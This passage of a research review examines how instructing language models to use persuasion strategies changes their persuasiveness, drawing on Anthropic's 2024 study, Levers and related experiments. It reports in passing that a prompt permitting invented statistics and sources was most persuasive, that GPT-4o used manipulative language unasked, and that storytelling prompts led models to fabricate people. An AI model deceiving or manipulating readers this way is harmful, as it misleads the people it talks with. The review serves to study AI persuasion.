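| Jose and colleagues | Count uses of doubt as a tactic | Classifier and each of three people | 0.03 to 0.37 |

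Jose and colleagues dropped "doubt" from their analysis because of the low agreement. Their human annotators also often disagreed with one another about it, with agreement scores of only 0.30 to 0.46. In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, human annotators marked only 58 percent of the techniques that the AI judge named, even counting techniques that only one of the two annotators marked. The ranking of common techniques is probably still right despite that much error, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

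Labelling errors usually make an instruction look less effective than it was. Suppose a storytelling instruction raises the true share of texts with a story from 20 to 90 percent. If a judge detects 80 percent of the stories and wrongly finds a story in 10 percent of the other texts, it will measure a rise from 24 to 73 percent, which is 49 points instead of 70. Labelling errors can also exaggerate the effect, for example if the judge counts every named person as a story and the instruction mainly adds names.

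### The same instruction in different models

Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 the same instructions for writing propaganda. The prompt asked for an extreme position, selective facts and an urgent tone, but did not name the techniques that classifiers later looked for in the articles. A separate classifier labelled 99 percent of GPT-4o's and Mistral's articles as propaganda, and 77 percent of Llama's.

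All three models used loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to group pride more often than human propagandists did. They differed more on two other techniques:

| Compared with human-written propaganda | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as often | No clear difference | Twice as often |
| Name-calling | No clear difference | A third as often | About half as often |

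An experiment that gave the propaganda prompt to GPT-4o would test a much more frightening text than one that gave it to Llama. If the two experiments got different results on whether propaganda persuades, the difference between the models could be the reason. The same problem can arise with instructions to use "storytelling" or "evidence", which each model may follow in its own way.

The exact ratios are less certain than the general difference. They come from counts per article, so longer articles have more room for each technique. The classifiers also made mistakes, such as flagging "praying for our state" after an earthquake as an appeal to group pride. Human annotators checked them only on Llama's articles. (Later experiments on naming manipulative tactics measure such cues in live conversations.)

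### Control over form

An instruction controls form well if it changes what the user asked to change and little else. Testing this requires measuring both how much the requested feature increases compared with the plain prompt and how much other features, such as length, tone and the number of facts, also change.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, turned this idea into a pair of formulas. They represented each text as a point, with one axis for each feature, so that a request becomes a movement from the original point to a target. The model's text usually lands somewhere else. Miscalibration measures how far it overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, and the second formula measures side effects:

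$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{distance requested}}$$

$$\text{side effects} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to the request}}{\text{total distance moved}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a rater scores from 0 to 10 how much of a text is narrative and counts its checkable facts. The researcher wants more narrative and the same number of facts.

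| | Narrative score | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Text under the plain prompt | 2 | 6 |
| Target | 8 | 6 |
| Text under the storytelling instruction | 6 | 3 |

The researcher asked for a rise of 6 in the narrative score and got 4, so miscalibration is 2/6, or 0.33. The text also lost 3 facts, so by Pythagoras it moved a total distance of 5, and the side effects are 3/5, or 0.6. The instruction worked, since the narrative score tripled. But if this text persuades fewer people than the plain one, the missing facts could be the reason. The side-effects figure also depends on treating one fact as equal to one point of narrative. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by scaling each feature to the range found in a large collection of ordinary texts.

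In one study, models rewrote 64 texts, each with 32 goals for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models were better calibrated. Llama 3.1's median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects barely improved, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718, which means the unrequested changes to a text were slightly larger than the requested ones.

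Many side effects matched associations found in ordinary writing. When the instruction asked only for text that was harder to read, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. It did worse when asked to make text harder to read but less formal than when asked to raise or lower both together. More detailed prompts improved calibration, but side effects remained severe. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a median of 0.673 for side effects, lower than any model's median with one attempt. A researcher preparing written messages could easily use this method, but in a live conversation it would slow every reply.

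The features in that test are simple enough for a formula to score, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 13 qualities such as "friendly", "expert" and "empathetic". For each quality, an AI judge compared a reply written under an instruction to show it with a neutral reply of about the same length, and decided which showed more of a given quality. If the instruction had no effect, each reply would win half the time.

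Asking for a quality generally produced it, but also changed other qualities. Comparisons on those other qualities came out an average of 16.6 percentage points away from an even split. Some of that is unavoidable, because "caring" and "empathetic" mean nearly the same thing. Other changes are harder to predict from the words. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly reply made it less professional in six of the eight models. For Gemma 4 31B, the friendly reply seemed more professional in only 16 percent of comparisons.

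When Cho and colleagues changed prompts to ask for both qualities, as in "friendly but professional", the unwanted change shrank by an average of 28.5 points, but the quality originally requested lost 13.5. They found a likely reason in one smaller model, whose friendliness consisted partly of words like "wonderful" and offers of further help. These also made it seem less professional, and removing them made the reply more professional but less friendly.

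Telling a model to use one persuasive strategy can also make it use others more. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 12 older models to change somebody's mind with emotional arguments, with rational arguments, or without a specified method. They concluded that the default was closer to rational persuasion. The emotional instruction increased words for emotion, but also words for insight and certainty, which the researchers had chosen as signs of rational persuasion. Angry words, however, were most common under the default prompt in most models. Human judges also found more appeals to consistency, liking and social proof in the emotional texts than in the rational ones.

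The emotional and rational prompts also described the listener's gender and personality, which may have caused part of the change from the default. Counting words is also a crude test of reasoning, since a very bad argument can contain "definitely". Even so, a result for "emotional arguments" from these prompts would cover several methods at once.

### When the default already contains the strategy

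These measurements affect how to read an experiment in which a strategy instruction makes no difference. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{effect of the instruction} = (u_s - u_p) \times E + S$$

Here $u_s$ is the share of texts that use the strategy under the instruction, $u_p$ is the share that use it under the plain prompt, $E$ is how much the strategy adds to persuasion when a text uses it, and $S$ is the effect of everything else the instruction changes.

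Suppose logical argument and storytelling each add 5 points when present, and neither instruction has side effects. Stories are rare in plain texts, but logical argument already appears in 77 percent of them, which is about its rate in the audit when models were told to persuade.

| Instruction | Use under the plain prompt | Use under the instruction | Effect of the instruction | People needed per group |
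|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue logically | 77% | 95% | 0.9 points | 7,750 |
| Tell a story | 5% | 90% | 4.25 points | 350 |

The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula with a standard deviation of 20. An experiment with 500 people per group would probably detect the benefit of the storytelling instruction but miss the benefit of the logical one. The researchers might then conclude that only the storytelling strategy works, even though in this example both strategies are equally effective by assumption.

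Dividing the effect of the instruction by the change in use gives back the 5 points (0.9 / 0.18 = 5) only if $S$ is zero. If the logical instruction also makes the text colder, and this lowers the effect by 1 point, the total effect becomes −0.1 and the same division gives −0.6, so a useful strategy looks slightly harmful.

The formula also treats a strategy as either present or absent, although a text can contain one statistic or ten. Asking a model for more of something it already does can still make its arguments more persuasive. The evidence prompt in *Levers* did this even though models readily give reasons unasked. The number of factual claims is one possible explanation for that prompt's lead.

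A prohibition design avoids some of the difficulty by forbidding the strategy and measuring how much persuasion falls. In the invented example, if a ban cut logical argument from 77 to 10 percent of texts and changed nothing else, persuasion would fall by 3.35 points. Detecting that drop would take about 560 people per group instead of 7,750. A ban can also have side effects, so it needs the same compliance check as an instruction.

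## Strategy instructions in single written arguments

Most experiments on single written messages compare a language model with a human writer, or a persuasive message with an irrelevant one. The model-human comparisons pooled by Hölbling and colleagues include seven estimates from single messages. Far fewer experiments vary the instructions a model gets on how to argue and then measure whether readers change their minds. The best-known early example is Anthropic's April 2024 study.

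### Anthropic's four prompts

Anthropic chose 28 topics on which few people have settled opinions, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Each topic had one claim on either side, making 56 claims. Five versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote an argument of about 250 words for every claim under each of four prompts:

- *Compelling case*: convince somebody who is undecided, sceptical or opposed.
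- *Role-playing expert*: act as an expert persuasive writer and mix pathos, logos and ethos.
- *Logical reasoning*: justify the claim with convincing logic.
- *Deceptive*: make the argument as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument for it. Three people read each argument. Most participants either kept the same rating or raised it by one point. For the control, Claude 2 wrote arguments against indisputable facts.

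The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Anthropic also concluded that logical reasoning and evidence, even false evidence, worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, and that different prompts suited different models.

### How much the comparison can support

Anthropic reported that the deceptive prompt produced the most persuasive arguments and that the logic prompt did better than the rhetoric prompt. Its written findings don't separately discuss how these prompts compare with the compelling-case prompt, the closest of the four to a plain prompt, but a chart gives the scores for each prompt and model. Anthropic tested the differences between models, and between models and human writers, for statistical significance, but reported no such tests for the differences between prompts.

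The main score for each model is an average over all four prompts. A model that raised support by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 points under the four prompts would score 0.4, the same as a model that raised it by 0.4 under every prompt. Anthropic found no significant difference between Claude 3 Opus, its most persuasive model, and the human writers. Because that comparison uses the average, Opus may have done better or worse than the humans under any one prompt.

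The sample was also small for comparing prompts. With 56 claims and three readers for each argument, every prompt received 168 ratings per model, or 840 across the five models. If changes in support have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is an assumption, the earlier sample-size formula gives these limits:

| Comparison | Ratings per average | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
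|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, all five models together | 840 | 0.14 points |
| Two prompts, one model | 168 | 0.31 points |
| One prompt's lead in one model against its lead in another | 168 | 0.43 points |

In *Levers*, the evidence prompt outperformed the plain prompt by about 0.12 standard deviations. A study the size of Anthropic's would detect this difference about two-thirds of the time with all the models pooled, but less than a fifth of the time within a single model. The finding that different prompts work best for different models is therefore the least secure of the three, since chance alone would produce some variation between models.

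Three readers per argument are too few to identify the best individual arguments, but this matters less when comparing prompts, because each prompt's average covers 56 different arguments per model and much of the disagreement between readers averages out. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a reanalysis of the data, compared pairs of people who read the same argument and started from the same rating. One person's change of mind only weakly predicted the other's. Anthropic also tried using models as raters, but their scores didn't correlate well with people's. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) shows a similar pattern of disagreement averaging out. Its raters agreed little about which arguments were persuasive, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.188, but their combined ranking of 22 debaters was highly stable.

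Two of the prompts combine several instructions, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The deceptive prompt gives permission to lie, but it also mentions facts, statistics and sources, which may have led the models to write more specific arguments. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have needed a prompt that asked for true statistics. A later experiment tested deliberate fabrication in conversations. The expert prompt asks for logic and credibility as well as emotion, so its results can't show how persuasive an appeal to emotion alone would have been.

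### What the prompts did to the text

Anthropic released its arguments and ratings, and several researchers have reused them. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how*, compared the wording of Opus's arguments and the human ones. On average, Opus wrote at a school grade level of 13.3 and people at 12.2. Opus also used a wider vocabulary and more moral words, such as "dignity", "suffering" and "protect".

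The expert prompt lowered the reading level of Opus's arguments to that of the human writers, and it was the only prompt that produced arguments with a more positive tone than theirs. The instruction therefore changed more than the mix of appeals. If readers responded differently to the expert arguments, the simpler sentences could be part of the reason.

This is only a partial check of whether the model followed its instructions, because Carrasco-Farré compared the arguments from each prompt with human writing and not with those from the compelling-case prompt. The analysis also appears to count every argument three times, once for each reader, since the word counts it lists are all multiples of three. That would make the p-values too small. The overall difference in reading level is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the difference in tone, with a p-value of 0.036,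 may not be. Carrasco-Farré didn't compare how much the arguments from each prompt changed readers' views.

Two more recent projects look for strategies in the finished texts. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses all 3,939 ratings in a task where a model predicts a reader's final rating from the claim, the argument and the initial rating. It describes arguments using six strategies, including justification and attacks on reputation. *Persuasion Index* (2026) applies a set of rhetorical measures to 3,882 of the ratings. Work like this can show that arguments with a certain feature tend to persuade people more, but not that telling a model to add the feature would help, because texts that have it may differ in many other ways.

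### What a plain prompt achieves

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence on prompts that don't specify a strategy. It reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the first, the researchers asked the model to try its best to write a message of about 200 words that could persuade a reader to support a public smoking ban, without naming a method. The model wrote 50 messages, and people competing for a $100 bonus wrote another 50. In a third condition, other participants each read five of the model's messages and picked the one they thought would be most persuasive. The second experiment did the same for a ban on assault weapons.

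| Message | Smoking ban, points above control | Assault weapons ban, points above control |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Written by the model, chosen by a person from five | 5.04 | 2.35 |

A third experiment, on a carbon tax and three other policies, found an effect of 3.15 points for the model's messages. None of the three experiments had a strategy condition, so the study can't show whether telling the model which strategy to use would have made its messages more persuasive. It does test another easy way to improve on the plain prompt, which is to generate several messages and have a person choose. Across the two experiments, this added 0.94 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88.

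The readers also rated the writer of each message, and almost all of them assumed the writer was human. They rated the model as more logical, better informed, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers. Telling the model to use stories would therefore probably have changed its messages more than telling it to be logical.

Bai and colleagues found some evidence that the model's messages were persuasive partly because readers saw the author as factual, logical and calm. They warn against reading much into this kind of analysis. The study did not randomly assign those impressions, and readers may call the author logical because they have already been persuaded.

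### Fitting a message to its reader

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, varied the instruction by having GPT-3 and ChatGPT rephrase real political advertisements to appeal to people either high or low in openness to experience, a preference for novelty over the familiar. A separate model then scored the new versions for openness. GPT-3's two versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations on average, while ChatGPT's differed by 0.51.

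For each model, about 800 British participants each rated ten of the rephrased advertisements for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. With ChatGPT, ratings were 0.03 points higher for each standard deviation closer the advertisement's openness score was to the reader's own. With GPT-3, the difference was 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was larger for the model that followed the instruction better, but two models are not enough to establish a pattern.

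Even the 0.03 is probably too high, because Simchon and colleagues used only the ten pairs per model whose versions differed most. They also measured perceived persuasiveness, not attitude change. The study has no plain-prompt comparison, in which participants would see advertisements that the model had just been told to make more persuasive.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and Bai and colleagues for the view that prompts for emotional messages persuade less than prompts for logical ones, but neither of the cited studies included an emotional prompt.

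Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive they told GPT-4o to be. The model predicted outcomes, such as whether a student would pass a course, and explained its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they came with explanations, but the style had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their decisions. When told to be extremely persuasive, GPT-4o also used exaggerated and manipulative language, although it had not been told to exaggerate or manipulate.

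Among studies of single messages, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) has the best plain comparison. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. One group read a generic message, the plain version, and another read a message tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

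Nearly all the versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than the control. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the generic message would persuade least and motivational interviewing most. But the tailored message and the direct conversation did about as well as the generic message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a one-point benefit from tailoring.

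The model had followed its instructions. Argyle and colleagues converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning, and texts from the same condition clustered together. When they did this with one-sentence summaries of each text's core argument, the conditions overlapped. The experiments therefore compared different presentations of much the same arguments. An instruction to cite evidence is meant to change the arguments themselves, so the lack of a benefit from tailoring is weak evidence about whether such an instruction would work.

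In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but tailoring them with data about the reader again made no statistically significant difference.

### Emotion, stories and donations

The rewriting experiment by Chen and Eger comes closer to testing emotion on its own, because the rewrites kept the meaning. In more than half of the cases, readers found both versions equally convincing. In the rest, more emotion made the argument more convincing more often than it made it less convincing. The experiment compared existing arguments with their rewrites and did not test a plain prompt. Readers judged how convincing the arguments were but did not report whether their own opinions changed.

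That seems to conflict with Anthropic's remark that emotional language worked less well than logic, but both could be right. Chen and Eger left the content in place, whereas Claude had about 250 words for the whole argument, so words used to stir the reader's feelings left fewer for evidence. If that is the explanation, emotional language would weaken a short message more than a long one. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the length.

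Carrasco-Farré describes an experiment by Breum and colleagues that compared more strategies. Llama 2 wrote arguments about climate change built around different social appeals, and human judges found those based on knowledge, trust, status and support the most effective. As in Chen and Eger's study, the judges rated the text. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, 348 people in one experiment and 386 in another read health messages by GPT-4 or by a person. Hölbling and colleagues list it among the studies where the model did not outdo human writers. Like other comparisons with human writers, it doesn't show whether telling a model to use a story makes its writing more persuasive.

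Donation studies test persuasion with money at stake. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals, but it varied the writer and the degree of personalization, not a named strategy. Two other studies varied style in chatbot conversations instead of written appeals. One changed how emotional the chatbot's language was, and the other, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), changed the personality it expressed. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, these changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their decisions to donate. Both studies compared one style with another, so they don't show how a chatbot told only to raise money would have done.

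## Eight prompts compared in political conversations

Few of the single-message studies compared a named strategy with a plain prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Levers*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They randomly assigned each conversation to one of the six strategy prompts, the menu prompt or the plain prompt.

The data come from three preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers published their plans in advance. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part in more than one study. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each conversation, a participant discussed one of 707 policy positions with one of 19 models. Participants had to stay for two turns to earn a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten.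 Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The studies produced four sets of conversations, each with its own comparison of the eight prompts:

- *Study 1, first conversation*: 13 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to GPT-4o, on ten issues.
- *Study 1, second conversation*: GPT-4o only, on the much longer list of issues.
- *Study 2*: two sizes of Llama 3.1, plus GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.
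- *Study 3*: two versions of GPT-4o, plus GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

Together these sets contain 79,445 conversations that used one of the eight prompts, or nearly 10,000 for each. The standard error of the difference between a strategy prompt and the plain prompt is about 0.23 points, so the combined data had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 points. These estimates are far more precise than those from any of the experiments on single messages.

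### The wording of the prompts

All eight prompts opened with the same general instructions, including one to make people who already agreed with the position agree even more. The plain prompt added only a sentence telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Each of the six strategy prompts added a paragraph with the same structure. It described the canvasser's role, gave directions for the method, and named the model's "primary persuasive tool". It then told the model to keep to the approach throughout while still responding to what the person said.

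The evidence and debate prompts had the model start arguing at once, while the deep canvassing and moral reframing prompts had it ask questions first. The debate prompt listed 13 kinds of argument to draw on, from Blumenau and Lauderdale's research on parliamentary rhetoric. Metaphors and personal attacks were the two weakest kinds in their experiment, and the list includes metaphors but not personal attacks.

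The menu prompt repeated the directions for all six strategies almost word for word, which made it by far the longest of the eight.

### Results against the plain prompt

The table gives each prompt's effect on agreement, in percentage points, minus the effect of the plain prompt. A positive number means that people agreed more after a conversation under that prompt than after one under the plain prompt.

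| Prompt | All four sets (95% confidence interval) | Study 1, first | Study 1, second | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | +1.41 | +2.65 | +2.05 | +2.81 |
| Menu | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | +1.29 | +0.86 | +1.73 | +1.87 |
| Debate | +1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.72 | +1.16 |
| Social norms | +0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −0.91 |
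| Storytelling | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | −0.64 | +0.75 | +0.32 | −0.80 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 |

To combine the four sets, Hackenburg and colleagues took an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates:

$$\text{combined effect} = \frac{\sum_i d_i / SE_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / SE_i^2}$$

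Here $d_i$ is the difference from the plain prompt in set $i$ and $SE_i$ is its standard error. For the evidence prompt the standard errors are 0.48, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.47, so the second conversation of Study 1 gets about a third of the weight and Study 2 about a fifth. The result is 2.29.

Naming a strategy did not by itself make the model more persuasive. Of the six named strategies, two beat the plain prompt, two did worse, and two, social norms and storytelling, made no detectable difference. The estimates for those last two are precise enough to rule out an average gain of much more than half a point. All five differences that are clearly above or below zero would remain statistically significant after a Holm correction for testing seven prompts.

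The weaker strategies still persuaded people. The plain prompt raised agreement by 8.34 points over the control group, so deep canvassing raised it by roughly 6.8. People stayed engaged in the deep canvassing conversations, sending an average of 6.6 messages in Study 3, compared with 5.8 under the plain prompt and 5.4 under the evidence prompt. Deep canvassing produced the longest conversations in all four sets but was the least or nearly the least persuasive strategy in each.

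The ranking of the prompts varied. In the first conversation of Study 1, the debate prompt scored higher than the evidence prompt, although the difference was small enough to be chance. In Study 3, the best and worst prompts were 6.3 points apart, compared with 2.8 to 3.5 points in the other sets. Deep canvassing reduced persuasion by less than a point in two sets and by about three and a half points in Study 3, which is much more variation than chance could explain. Its combined estimate of −1.53 is therefore an average over quite different situations, and the narrow interval around it is little help in predicting how the prompt would perform with another model. The evidence prompt's four estimates vary no more than chance could explain.

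Unlike the other studies, Study 3 used only recent commercial models, which may be one reason the gap between its prompts was wider. If so, the choice of strategy may matter more with a capable model than with a weak one.

### What "27 percent more persuasive" means

The best-known figure from the study is that the evidence prompt was 27 percent more persuasive than the plain prompt. It comes from dividing the difference between their effects by the plain prompt's effect:

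$$\frac{10.60 - 8.34}{8.34} = 0.27$$

The 27 percent gain amounts to 2.26 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who would have finished at 69 after a plain conversation would, on average, have finished at about 71. It doesn't mean that agreement rose by 27 points or that 27 percent more people changed their minds. The figure differs slightly from 2.29 because the researchers averaged each prompt's effect over the control group separately.

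People can easily leave out the baseline when they repeat the figure. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, gives the comparison as a basic prompt to be persuasive. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports only that prompting can boost persuasion "by up to 27%", which readers could easily take as a comparison with a model that isn't trying to persuade anyone.

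Percentage gains are also hard to compare across techniques, because each technique has its own baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, nearly twice the percentage gain from the evidence prompt. That figure matches the result for the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points when a second model chose its replies. The gain was 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the evidence prompt. In the larger Llama model, which started from 7.64 points, the same method added 2.1 points, or 28 percent.

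### Letting the model choose among known strategies

The menu prompt tests the objection that a capable model should choose its own method once it knows the options. A person's reasons may call for evidence at one moment and a story at another, and a model told to use a single method throughout cannot adapt.

The menu prompt beat the plain prompt in all four sets, by 1.37 points overall. But it fell short of the evidence prompt by 0.92 points in a direct comparison of their averages (confidence interval about 0.5 to 1.4). The shortfall was 1.8 points in the second conversation of Study 1 and 0.9 in Study 3, but only 0.1 and 0.3 in the other two sets.

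The menu prompt included all the directions for using evidence, so a model that followed only those would have done about as well, on average, as it did under the evidence prompt. The models evidently didn't do this consistently, and they made fewer factual claims under the menu prompt. Either they couldn't identify which strategy would work best, or they used several because the prompt encouraged mixing them. The prompt's wording makes the second explanation plausible. A prompt that described the strategies and told the model to use only the best one would be a fairer test of whether it can identify that strategy.

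The menu prompt still looks like a good choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which strategy is best. The six named strategies gained an average of only 0.2 points over the plain prompt, so picking one at random would have gained much less than offering the model all six. The debate prompt, which also told the model to combine many kinds of argument, did about as well as the menu prompt.

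The reason the menu prompt beat the plain one is less clear. Besides letting the model choose a strategy, it gave the model a canvasser's role and several hundred words of advice, and either might have helped. The role alone can't have helped much, since the storytelling and social norms prompts included it and were no more persuasive than the plain one, unless their directions made the model less persuasive and the role offset that.

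### Prompting compared with personalization and post-training

The same studies also varied the model, its training and the information it had about the person, so they roughly show how much a strategy instruction matters compared with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use evidence, instead of the plain prompt | 2.29 |
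| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Having a reward model choose each reply, Llama models | 2.32 |
| Having a reward model choose each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
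| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.94 with GPT-4o, 3.60 with GPT-4.5 |

Personalization had a small average effect, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the model that selected replies. No method increased persuasion by as much as one point. An instruction to use evidence, which requires no knowledge of the person, had about five times the average effect of personalization.

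The researchers report each prompt's effect averaged over personalized and unpersonalized conversations, so it is unclear whether moral reframing did better when the model already had the person's reasons and could spend less time asking about them.

The reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, selected each of the chatbot's replies from at least a dozen drafts. With the Llama models, this method gained 2.32 points, almost exactly as much as the evidence prompt, which was a paragraph of text, gained over the plain one.

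The reward model helped commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between. The reward model also compared only replies written under the same prompt. If it had compared an evidence-based reply with a story, the differences might have been larger and the choice might have helped more. The system would then have chosen the strategy by predicted results, whereas the menu prompt left that choice to the language model.

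Training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference to their persuasiveness. The comparison is slightly uneven because these models received none of the eight prompts, while the models they were compared with used all eight. But those prompts outperformed the plain one by only about 0.3 points on average, so adjusting for this difference couldn't reveal a large gain from the training.

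Switching from the older version of GPT-4o to the newer one increased persuasion more than any strategy instruction did. The researchers believe that the two versions are the same size and differ in the general training that OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. OpenAI presumably didn't design that training to persuade British people on policy issues such as housing.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The GPT-4o figure is for two versions that happened to differ a lot, and the estimate for computing power comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways. The table measures prompting only by the evidence prompt, the most successful of seven alternatives to the plain prompt. That prompt beat deep canvassing by 3.8 points, a larger margin than the newer GPT-4o's over the older one, so a poorly chosen strategy can cancel the advantage of a better model.

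Among people who had initially disagreed, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and post-training raised agreement by 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 for the average combination.

### When a strategy fails because the model uses it badly

Moral reframing and deep canvassing come from research in which people persuaded other people. Their poor results in *Levers* might mean that they are weak methods for changing opinions on policy, or that language models are bad at them. The evidence shows only that these strategies were less effective as the models carried them out in this setting. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that it can't establish that the methods themselves are weak.

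The models did at least attempt the strategies they were assigned. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from 0 to 100 on how far each one used each strategy, with the original prompts as definitions. Under every strategy prompt, the assigned strategy received the highest average score. No human raters confirmed the scores, and GPT-4o had conducted nearly half of the conversations, so the researchers advise treating the exact numbers with caution. They see no reason to expect human ratings to be dramatically different.

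But a high score for storytelling means only that the model told a story, not that the story was good. Some of the prompts also required things that a chatbot can't easily provide. For the storytelling prompt, the model had to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so in practice it had to invent a person. The consent form had warned participants that they might be talking with an AI, and anyone who remembered this had little reason to believe that the person existed. For the social norms prompt, the model had to begin by establishing that it and the participant belonged to the same community, which a human volunteer who lives nearby can do honestly but a chatbot can't easily do.

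Deep canvassing has a similar difficulty. It is supposed to work by making people feel heard, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see AI as less empathic than humans. Evidence may be less affected, since a statistic about waiting times doesn't depend on the feelings of whoever quotes it.

To separate the effect of a strategy from how well the model carried it out, researchers would have to give the same directions to skilled human canvassers and see whether the strategies ranked differently. *Levers* had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes it less likely that models are poor persuaders in general, but a model could be excellent overall and still be bad at telling stories.

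If telling a chatbot to use deep canvassing makes it less persuasive, it makes little practical difference to someone choosing a prompt whether the method or the model is responsible. The cause matters more for predicting how later models will perform, because a model that listened better, or that people trusted more, might reverse the result.

### How far the results apply

The comparison measured agreement immediately after the conversation. In Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the evidence prompt's lead faded at the same rate, less than a point would remain.

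The lead might also disappear over time. Conversations with GPT-4o were initially 2.94 points more persuasive than a written message, but a month later the difference was less than 0.2 points, because the effect of the written message had faded more slowly. The later estimate is imprecise, but it shows that an immediate advantage needn't last. The published results don't break down the follow-up by prompt. This matters particularly for deep canvassing, because the door-to-door experiment by Broockman and Kalla that made the method well known was about lasting reductions in prejudice, while *Levers* mostly measured immediate reactions to policies such as building high-speed rail.

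The participants were volunteers on a paid survey site, not a representative sample of the UK. Hackenburg and colleagues got essentially the same results after reweighting their data to match the census by age, sex and education, but the check they published covers only the comparison between models, not the one between prompts. They also cite earlier research in which effects among paid online participants correlated strongly with effects in national samples. That correlation supports the order of the prompts more than the exact size of their effects. Even so, people who sign up for surveys and pass a writing test may be unusually willing to read a reply full of facts.

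Willingness to read matters even more outside an experiment. Participants had agreed to spend time on the study, and most stayed well beyond the two turns required for payment. AISI notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, detailed political conversations in ordinary life. If most would leave after one reply, a prompt that works by accumulating facts over seven turns could lose much of its advantage, and a good opening story might do relatively better. The experiment didn't compare the prompts among people who were free to ignore the chatbot from the start, so it can't show whether this would happen.

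The result also concerns opinions, and the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the same prompt may not be the best at getting people to act.

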